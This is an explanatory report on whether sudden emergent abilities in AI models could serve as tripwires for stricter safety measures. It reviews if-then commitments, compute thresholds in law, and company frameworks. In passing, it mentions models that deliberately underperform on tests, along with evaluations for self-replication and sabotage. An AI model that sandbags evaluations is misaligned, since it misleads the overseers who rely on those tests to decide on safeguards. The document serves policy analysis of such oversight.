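# Tests for emergence as triggers for stricter AI safety requirements

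## What is a safety tripwire, and why might emergence be one?

A safety tripwire is a measurement result, fixed in advance, that obliges an AI developer to take a stated safety step, such as locking down a model or pausing its training. The idea grew out of the frontier safety policies that AI companies began to publish in 2023, which tie stricter safeguards to a model's abilities or risks. Emergence in machine learning is when larger models show abilities that smaller models lacked and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. It matters for tripwires because developers test their models at intervals, and an ability that appears suddenly between two tests may be in use before any safeguard against it exists.

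### How language models grow, and how developers test them

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which start out random. In training, the network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm then slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody writes in rules of grammar or facts about the world. As CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains, programmers specify how the network learns and find out afterwards what it can do.

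Scaling a model up means using more parameters, more text and more computing power, or "compute". Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, put the average growth in training compute at four to five times a year between 2010 and 2024. One measure of a model's performance, called loss, is low when the model gives high probability to the right next token. Loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow, and a fitted curve of this sort is called a scaling law. In the simplest version, loss equals (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one, so every tenfold increase in N cuts the loss by the same percentage.

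Engineers care about loss, but a safety team needs a benchmark to find out whether a model can write working malware. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmark scores tend to rise as loss falls, but much less evenly. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports that on three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%.

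A score also depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability, which can change results a good deal. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recommended at least some extra training in following instructions and using tools, plus access to a command line, room for step-by-step reasoning and a way to manage long tasks. A tester who skips these steps may record a failure where a more determined user would succeed. A pass shows that the model has the ability, so it is stronger evidence than a fail, which may mean only that nobody found the right prompt.

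### The if-then idea

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), written when the organisation was still called ARC Evals, proposed that a developer should name the observations that would indicate further scaling is unsafe, describe the protections it currently relies on, explain how it will test for warning signs, commit to pausing if the model's abilities exceed what the protections can handle, and let outsiders check that it keeps these commitments. The main example was biological weapons. If a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work, its developer would need information security strong enough to prevent theft of the model's weights (its trained parameters) and controls strong enough to stop users from getting that help.

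Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy a week earlier, crediting ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano with the framework. Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens, and promised to pause scaling whenever its models outgrew its ability to comply with the next level. It also presented the pause as an incentive to solve the safety problem, since doing so would allow further scaling.

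Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea in 2023, stated it in general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary. Much of the appeal is political, because people who expect dangerous abilities next year can sign the same commitment as people who think such abilities will never arrive. The second group would expect to do little more than run some tests.

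*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six AI abilities as tripwires, including the ability to advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, and the ability to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Developers can't observe an ability directly and have to make decisions based on test results, so it is more useful to define a tripwire narrowly, as a test result that forces the developer to act.

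The if-then structure has since spread. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) recommend that Chinese regulators require developers to commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability. Some commitments have also loosened. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to follow alone.

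### What can happen between two tests

Models come in discrete sizes and serious tests take a long time, so a developer that intends to stop short of a dangerous level may train past it. To reduce this risk, Anthropic planned in 2023 to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods). It would also test every three months, to catch improvements from new tools or fine-tuning without a new training run. It aimed to design the tests to give a positive result while a sixfold safety buffer remained before the dangerous level.

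If D is the dangerous level of effective compute, the tests begin to come out positive at D/6. In the worst case, one test falls just below that point and finds nothing, and the next comes at four times as much compute, or about two thirds of D. The warning is late, but the model is still short of the dangerous level. If the buffer were smaller than the testing interval, training could pass D with no warning.

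All this assumes that capabilities improve smoothly enough for a given test score to reliably mark a model as six times short of danger. In an October 2024 entry in its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. The company judged the risk minimal for the time being, reasoning that capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. It also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, to avoid rushed elicitation. Accepting longer gaps in exchange for better tests is reasonable, but a sudden ability would do its damage during those gaps.

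Emergence might be a useful tripwire because an ability that appears suddenly would be harder to handle than the same ability developing predictably. CSET's example is a model that, at a certain scale, becomes able to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) has the same concern about sudden, surprising changes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, and recommends reports to a project's leadership at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model shows an ability from a list drawn up in advance. Kolt and colleagues argue, by analogy with pandemics, that waiting for good evidence can make a response less effective. Border closures work best while the evidence for them is thin, and may no longer work at all by the time the evidence is good.

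The addition scores show how little the usual evidence reveals about the kind of suddenness that matters here. The jump from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters is a factor of more than thirteen. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that made the term popular, notes that compute rose roughly in step with parameters in most model families of that period. A developer testing at every fourfold increase in compute would therefore have taken one more measurement, at around 52 billion parameters. The three published scores are not enough to tell whether that measurement would have been, say, 30%, which would have warned the developer, or 9%, which would not have.

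### Sharp and unpredictable are separate claims

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) identify two properties in the usual descriptions of emergent abilities. Sharpness means the ability goes from absent to present almost at once. Unpredictability means nobody could have foreseen the scale at which this happens. The two are often discussed together, but either can occur without the other.

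A model's score on a task can rise sharply and still be quite predictable. If a task requires twenty correct steps, and we assume for simplicity that errors at different steps are independent, then four successive models that get each step right 70%, 80%, 90% and 99% of the time will complete the whole task about 0.1%, 1%, 12% and 82% of the time. On a chart of these scores, the ability seems to appear suddenly, but anyone who had tracked the per-step rate and expected it to keep climbing could have worked out the last score before the last model existed.

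Suppose five generations of models score no better than chance on a test of persuasion, the sixth scores slightly better, and each later generation gains three points. The ability is unpredictable, because no theory predicted that improvement would begin with the sixth generation, but it develops gradually. Ordinary periodic testing would detect it years before it became dangerous.

The distinction matters because sharp changes and unforeseen changes require different defences. A developer can prepare for a sharp but predictable change by forecasting it and having safeguards ready, and can handle a gradual but unforeseen one by testing often enough and leaving a buffer. An emergence tripwire would have to be designed for abilities that are both sharp and unforeseen, since only those get past both defences. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*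 (2024) treats abrupt improvement as necessary but not sufficient for calling an ability emergent, so a steep curve is not enough to identify one. The abruptness itself is also disputed because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, it may come from the choice of metric.

Researchers plot ability against scale, but safeguards take calendar time to build, and a change that looks sharp on the plot may be gradual in time. With compute growing four to five times a year, a thirteenfold increase takes between a year and a half and two years. The change becomes sudden if a developer skips the intermediate sizes and trains the large model next.

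### What a usable tripwire has to specify

A rule such as "act if dangerous abilities emerge" leaves everything to the judgement of the people it is supposed to bind. A usable tripwire has to specify five things in advance. Anthropic's 2023 test for autonomous abilities (early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help) illustrates each one.

- The quantity measured. Anthropic counted the share of tasks passed, from a provisional list of five, each meant to take a human expert two to eight hours. One success in ten tries counted as a pass.
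- The cut-off, which was half of the tasks.
- When the measurement happens and who makes it. Anthropic would run the test itself on the schedule described above, after consulting ARC Evals on the difficulty of the tasks.
- The lead time between the warning and the moment the safeguards must be ready. Here the policy had a sixfold margin in compute and no figure in months. The promise to pause filled the gap, since a developer that stops training can take as long as it needs, provided the warning comes before the dangerous model exists.
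- The required action. If the safeguards for the next level were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue. If they were not, it would pause and investigate whether the test had been too cautious. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, it would lock down the weights at once and consider deleting them.

A rule can meet all five requirements and still be a bad one. Two standards separate good tripwires from bad. The first is how often the test errs. METR warned in 2023 that nobody could be sure of building tests that reliably catch early signs of danger without constantly raising false alarms. Anthropic's autonomy test shows how a test can both miss dangerous models and raise false alarms, even when everyone follows the rules. The company set the pass mark at one success in ten because it expected that a model at that level could easily be improved. Suppose a model has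 exactly that chance on every try at every task, and that the tries are independent. It will pass any one task about 65% of the time and at least three of the five about 77% of the time, so the test will miss it about 23% of the time. A model half as reliable, with one success in twenty, will set off the alarm about 32% of the time. Adding tasks would reduce both errors but wouldn't fix weak elicitation, which lowers every score at once. Anthropic recorded in its log that some of its early tests lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

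The other standard is a link to harm, and Karnofsky wanted each tripwire tied to a plausible account of how that harm would happen. He looked for threats with a non-trivial chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion. He also proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in principle, such as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Tests that are easier to run would then serve as prerequisites, so that a model that failed one would very probably fail the limit eval.

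However, tests closely linked to harm are slow. CSET notes that after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, researchers needed almost a year to design and run trials of whether such models help people plan biological attacks. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers, calls quick benchmarks "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities". METR (2024) argued that a good continuous metric, one that rises gradually as a model improves, would let developers fit scaling laws, state their safety buffer as a number and forecast how close they are to needing new safeguards. But it said the obstacles to finding one include uncertainty about how AI would cause harm and the difficulty of building realistic tasks.

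Emergence does not easily meet this second standard. A sudden leap in three-digit addition endangers nobody, and a model that improves slowly and predictably until it can guide a novice through making a nerve agent is dangerous without any leap. The most plausible link between a jump and harm is the testing schedule. A jump in one ability is a reason to doubt that the testing intervals and safety buffers are wide enough to protect against other, more dangerous abilities.

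## What triggers do safety policies and laws use now?

None of the main AI safety policies and laws uses emergence as a trigger. Laws in Europe, California and New York single out models whose training takes more than a set number of computing operations. The leading companies' policies describe dangerous abilities in words, and the companies' executives judge whether a model has them. A few clauses come close to using emergence, because surprisingly large improvements or the speed of progress can trigger them, but most lead only to more testing or another report.

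### Laws that count computing operations

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or multiplication) used in training. Developers can estimate this total before training starts. Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per parameter per token of text, so the total is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold but well below California's threshold of 10^26.

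The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its benchmark results, its autonomy or how many people use it.

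Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories define measurable tiers of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and explain what they will do when a model reaches each tier. They also set "trigger points" for quick tests during a model's life, which can depend on elapsed time, training compute, the stage of development, or a change in the model's tools or users. When a model reaches a trigger point, the developer must run a test, and the consequences depend on the result and on the tiers the developer defined.

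California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, counts later fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. It has heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the state can fine them for breaking it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

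In each case, the legal threshold determines which developers must have a safety policy, but the developers largely decide what counts as dangerous. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for these laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It serves as the company's official framework in California and as its public summary under the European code, but OpenAI (2026) called its older, voluntary policy the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks. Anyone who wants to know what would make a developer add safeguards has to read the voluntary policies.

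### Why laws use compute, and where it fails

Lawmakers use compute as a stand-in for ability because it has several advantages over a test score. A developer knows the amount of compute in advance, so duties can apply before a dangerous model exists. Poor elicitation or a model that deliberately underperforms can't lower the figure. A compute threshold also spares small companies, which can't afford such large training runs. And because loss falls smoothly as compute rises, models above the threshold will tend to be more capable, at least among those built at the same time with similar methods.

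That last condition doesn't hold for long. Anthropic illustrates how progress adds up with a threefold improvement in algorithmic efficiency and a threefold increase in compute. If efficiency did triple every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and less than 10^25 a little over two years from now. A model trained then would be just as dangerous as today's but would fall below both thresholds.

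Training compute also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than earlier methods needed. Better tools and prompts add ability with no further training. Total compute also can't show which skills a model learned, such as writing poetry or writing malware.

The problem is worse for emergent abilities because nobody can know in advance what compute threshold would catch them. Moving the threshold wouldn't help much. Raising it to keep up with the largest models would exempt smaller, more efficient ones, and lowering it would burden many developers whose models are harmless. California has asked a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027. Compute is a sensible way to decide who has to run tests, but a poor way to decide who has to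 add safeguards.

### Company thresholds written in words

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold and a Critical one. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI promises to have safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs safeguards during development, and the framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

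OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance that suggest a model may have reached High or Critical. The results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which also weighs other evidence, such as how reliable the tests are, and can ask for slower studies, including laboratory trials. The group then makes a recommendation that OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject. The framework doesn't describe the tests in detail, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out, so readers can't learn from it what score would trigger this process.

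One of OpenAI's thresholds does contain a number. AI self-improvement becomes Critical if a model produces a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. The warning would come very late, since AI research would have been running at five times its 2024 speed for months before anyone could confirm it. The leading indicator, "a superhuman research-scientist agent", might come earlier but has no number.

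The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also describes its "critical capability levels" in words. In AI research, for example, one level is the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. The company looks for these levels with "early warning evaluations", each of which has an alert threshold. It aims to set the threshold low enough that the alert goes off if a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. This accounts for progress between tests, but choosing the threshold requires an assumption about how fast scores can rise. An ability that went from nothing to the critical level between two rounds would not set off the alert beforehand.

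The current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and has four thresholds. They cover help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and the automation of research. A model crosses the threshold for new weapons if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world who can do the work. Anthropic writes that it can't yet describe in highly specific detail, in advance, which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

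Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on its models' abilities, their protections and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development should go ahead. If their case depends heavily on arguing that Anthropic's models add little to the risks other developers already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve it. Some thresholds also come with specific commitments. For example, at the threshold for known weapons, Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as today's.

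### What happened when OpenAI reached a Critical threshold

OpenAI had to apply its Critical threshold for the first time in August 2026. After a few days of tests on an upcoming model called Astra, OpenAI announced on August 7 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model at that level can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. Earlier models had reached only High.

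Without waiting for certainty, OpenAI tightened security around Astra, paused internal uses of the model that didn't meet the new requirements, and began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

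A threshold written in words, with no fixed score, helped cause these expensive steps. OpenAI also cited a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the pause the threshold would have caused alone.

The episode also showed a gap in the policy. OpenAI had a threshold and a test, but had to work out much of the required action after the policy had been triggered. The 2025 framework called for a halt in development until OpenAI had specified safeguards for Critical models, and the company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On August 18, OpenAI was still planning the update. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the stricter controls, while a significant number of other jobs stayed paused. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already pointed out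 the missing responses in 2025.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. The company released the model two days later with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). About four weeks had passed between the first official doubt and the public release, which is not much time to design and test safeguards. OpenAI managed this partly because it was willing to stop some of its training.

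### The clauses closest to an emergence trigger

The nearest thing to a trigger for emergence is an exception in OpenAI's rules about which models it must test. Small updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) don't usually need a new assessment, but they do if they have "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Any new safeguards then depend on the results of that assessment.

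The clause doesn't specify how large an increase has to be, or who must have failed to expect it. A developer can strictly call a result unexpected only if it has a written forecast to compare it with. In 2023, Anthropic promised to forecast its models' abilities before each training run, including the chance that the model would reach the next safety level. But the forecasts were internal, meant only to inform people such as executives and the board, and there were no consequences if they were wrong. A developer could make forecasts into a real trigger by recording them with an outside body and promising to act whenever a result exceeded the forecast by a stated margin. None of the policies described here does this.

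Other clauses apply when something changes, even if the change was expected. Anthropic must publish an extra risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It has 30 days to do the same for a model used only inside the company, if that model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. Its threshold for automated research depends partly on whether AI progress has doubled in speed, and OpenAI similarly uses a fivefold speed-up. Both concern the overall pace of progress, so a single new ability could appear suddenly without affecting either.

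The European code is the only one of these texts that explicitly mentions emergence as something to look for. Signatories must include open-ended testing in their evaluations to find unexpected behaviours and emergent properties. Finding such a behaviour or property doesn't commit the developer to any particular safeguard.

There is good reason for this caution, because most safeguards address a specific kind of harm. If a developer discovers that its model can help with nerve agents, it knows to block those requests and protect the weights from theft. If the model instead became unexpectedly good at translating Sumerian, the developer would learn that its forecasts are unreliable, but not which safeguard to add. The sensible response to that kind of surprise is to test more widely and more often, which is roughly what OpenAI and the European code require.

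### How one threshold went from a number to a judgement

Anthropic's 2023 test for autonomous abilities had a cut-off of half the tasks. This looked like the most precise threshold in any company's policy, but people soon disagreed over what would happen if a model reached it.

Anthropic's policy could be read in two ways. One passage counted a model as AI Safety Level 3 if it had a "50% aggregate success rate" on the tasks, which would mean that it needed Level 3 safeguards. Another passage described the tests as early warnings with a safety buffer, which would make that score only a signal to stop and investigate. In 2024, an outside critic accused Anthropic of quietly treating a binding threshold as a mere warning line, but later withdrew the charge on the grounds that the policy had been ambiguous.

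The policy was also ambiguous about whether Anthropic could change the test tasks without amending it. The original tasks were placeholders, and Anthropic replaced them in later testing without an amendment. In October 2024, it acknowledged that the policy could be read as requiring one, though it believed the new tasks were a better test of the same level of ability. Neither ambiguity did any harm, because no model had reached the cut-off. However, a numerical cut-off is binding only if the policy also specifies what the number measures and what the company must do when a model reaches it.

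Version 2.0 of the policy, published that same month, turned the threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would prompt more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but would no longer trigger higher safety standards automatically. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original threshold while still learning about the threats, and had since concluded that these abilities, at that level, did not call for Level 3 protections. If that was right, the old rule would have imposed burdensome protections unnecessarily.

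The same version dropped the requirement to fix tests in advance. Instead, Anthropic would have to make a positive case that each model was far enough from the dangerous level. The company argued that predefined tests can miss emerging risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, called the update a step backwards because it replaced measurable thresholds with qualitative descriptions. The change let Anthropic use better tests as soon as they became available, but outsiders could no longer name a result that would force it to act.

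Anthropic also added a threshold for AI research and, in March 2025, split it in two. A model would reach the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It would reach the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. At AI R&D-4, Anthropic would need Level 3 security and a written case that it had identified the risks of models pursuing misaligned goals and reduced them to acceptable levels.

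This threshold was defined only in words, but the policy compensated in two ways. If a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic could rule out AI R&D-4 on that basis alone. Anthropic also promised to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if its testing could not show that the model was sufficiently far below it.

The first feature was useful only while models failed the software tasks. After that, Anthropic had to judge whether a model could do a whole job, including parts that are hard to test, such as noticing that a project is not making progress. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

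Anthropic handled the doubt fairly well in practice. When it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6. That report included much of what would have been required if Anthropic had declared that the model had crossed the threshold. But the situation was very close to the one Anthropic's burden-of-proof rule was written for, and the company's own staff decided that the rule didn't apply.

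Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Anthropic no longer had to show that its models were below that threshold, which had become hard to do. The only remaining threshold for AI research was much higher. It applied to models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

### The argument over version 3.0

Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for the rewrite. It argued that the danger to society depends on all developers, so if one company pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the company that paused loses its chance to do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Version 3.0 therefore turned the strictest measures into recommendations for the whole industry and added the Risk Reports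 and a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the website of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, gives another reason, which has more to do with thresholds themselves. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could lead to very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it, and its own employees judged the evidence. This is a serious problem for any threshold defined in words, and it gets worse as the evidence becomes less clear.

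When the new version came out, Chris Painter, METR's policy director, raised the opposite worry in *Time* magazine, that without binary thresholds, danger could increase gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Opus 4.6 shows how this might happen. If dangerous capabilities are a little harder to rule out in each new model, and each report concludes that the risk is still acceptable, there may never be an obvious point at which to stop. A threshold creates such a point, even if its exact position is somewhat arbitrary.

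However, a binary threshold prevents this only if someone is willing to declare that a model has crossed it. The old policy relied on Anthropic to do that, and Williams and Freund doubted that the company would ever have paused. They point out that the old promise had an escape clause. The policy's first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From the second version on, a footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause but requires OpenAI to announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

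Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first, mainly because dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies, since eleven had adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic's. They came to favour it more after comparing the company's options. Anthropic could keep the promise to pause and fall behind if it ever had to do so. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more information. They preferred the last option because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that nobody will follow. They also valued the Risk Reports for covering some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

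Their argument is convincing about honesty but less so about safety. As Williams and Freund themselves observe, a published report that finds unacceptable risk but justifies going ahead would not affect governments and the public the way a company stopping work would. Anthropic also sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. If the obstacle is that no company can realistically stop alone, the natural remedy is a rule that applies to all of them. Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic, by its own logic, should push harder for regulation. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, took up part of this argument by proposing a starting point for safety standards that developers would share.

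Anthropic's current policy keeps a limited version of the pause. The company will delay development if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the AI research threshold, it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, and it can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are worse. The company expects to often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds.

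### A review or an automatic duty

The policies have moved towards using test results to trigger a review rather than to require a specific action. Reviewers can notice that a test was broken, or that a model passed because the answers had leaked into its training data. They can also respond to a danger that nobody had thought to test for, which matters if abilities can emerge without warning. And because a review is much less disruptive than a pause, a developer can set a lower threshold for triggering one.

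Anthropic's 2023 autonomy test can give a rough idea of the size of that last advantage. Suppose Anthropic had lowered the cut-off from three tasks to two and sent every alarm to a panel that reaches the right verdict four times out of five, whatever the test score. About 24% of models exactly at the dangerous level would then get through, almost the same as the 23% under the original rule, but false alarms for models half as reliable would fall from 32% to about 13%.

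The gain depends entirely on the panel, which can overturn a correct alarm as easily as a false one. If the panel is under pressure to approve releases and clears half of the dangerous models it reviews, about 53% of all dangerous models get through, more than twice as many as under the automatic rule. This pressure is likely to be strongest for the most dangerous models, because they will often be the most valuable.

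A policy also has to specify what happens during a review. OpenAI restricted Astra as soon as it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and confirmed the finding more than three weeks later. If it had waited for confirmation, its staff would have used the model under the old security rules for most of August.

Much of the dispute over whether to use automatic triggers or expert judgement is therefore about who reviews the evidence and what happens by default. A test result could bring in safeguards automatically and leave them in place until a panel lifts them. The panel could still correct a bad test, but the safeguards would stay in place while it deliberated or if it remained unsure. Anthropic had part of this arrangement in 2025, when it promised to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show otherwise, but the company made that decision itself. Outside reviewers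 would be a stronger check. Anthropic's current policy requires them only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks, or if a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the company has cut so much from the public report that readers can't judge its conclusions.

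## Which definitions of emergence can be turned into a test?

To use emergence as a tripwire, a developer needs a definition that gives a yes or a no when a tester applies it to a real model. It has to specify what to measure, which models to measure it on, and what result counts as a yes. Philosophers and complexity scientists mostly define emergence by how the behaviour of a whole system relates to its parts, while machine-learning researchers define it by comparing small models with large ones. Neither kind of definition shows whether a model is dangerous, and only the machine-learning one comes close to a test that a developer could run on a large model today. That test would also need a forecast and several cut-offs that the definition leaves out.

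### Definitions from physics and philosophy

In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could reconstruct the world from those laws. He argued that entirely new properties appear at each level of complexity, and that understanding them takes new concepts. For example, physicists had all the fundamental laws they needed to explain superconductivity about 30 years before they explained it.

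Anderson's main illustration is a series of molecules. Ammonia is a small pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top. About 30 billion times a second, the nitrogen slips through the base and turns the pyramid inside out. Hydrogen phosphide is twice as heavy and inverts at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had observed it inverting at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never inverts, so it stays left-handed or right-handed.

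Fixed handedness is a new property, but it arises because molecules flip between their mirror-image forms more slowly as they get heavier. A chemist could measure the rate of flipping but would have to choose how slow is slow enough. Anderson also held that phase transitions, such as the onset of superconductivity, are mathematically sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles. Real systems are finite, so his account gives a tester quantities to measure but no cut-off for emergence.

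In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2002) calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it can't be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. Chalmers thought consciousness was the only clear case. A language model's outputs can't qualify, because they follow from its parameters, its input and any random numbers used to pick tokens. A test for strong emergence in a model's abilities would therefore never trigger stricter requirements. CSET also sets strong emergence aside for deep learning.

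Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level. He calls emergence "a psychological property" because it depends on how interesting an observer finds the phenomenon and how hard it would be for them to deduce. Two honest testers could therefore examine the same model and disagree about whether its behavior is emergent.

In *Weak Emergence* (1997), Mark Bedau tried to define emergence without reference to an observer. He called a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the system's small-scale rules and outside conditions, but only by simulation. His simplest example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a live cell survives if two or three were. One starting pattern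 of five live cells, the R pentomino, grows and throws off debris for 1,103 steps before it settles down. As far as anyone knew, running the game was the only way to find this out.

For a language model, the rules would be the learning algorithm, and the outside conditions would include the training text and the random starting parameters. The ability to add three-digit numbers would be weakly emergent if nobody could derive it without, in effect, training the model. Bedau conceded that there is generally no proof that simulation is the only way to derive a behavior, and he knew of none even for the R pentomino. He also called weak emergence "the rule rather than the exception". Nearly every ability of every large model would probably qualify, so this test would trigger stricter requirements for all of them.

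Some philosophers doubt that Bedau made his definition independent of the observer. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports and tries to answer the objection that being impossible to derive is a fact about what we can know. Bedau held that even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to simulate. The dispute makes little difference to a safety team, because it has no proof either way.

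A more practical problem is that weakly emergent behaviour isn't always surprising. An observer can run many random starting patterns in the Game of Life, measure how often they soon produce a "glider" (a small pattern that travels across the grid), and use that to predict the frequency for new random patterns quite accurately, even though each individual case still needs a simulation. Similarly, an ability could be weakly emergent and still follow a scaling law.

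### Comparing small models with large ones

Jason Wei and colleagues started from a definition that comes from Anderson by way of the researcher Jacob Steinhardt: emergence is when quantitative changes in a system lead to qualitative changes in behaviour. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* narrows this to abilities that are "not present in smaller models" but are present in larger ones. On a chart of score against scale, performance stays close to random guessing up to some point and then rises well above it.

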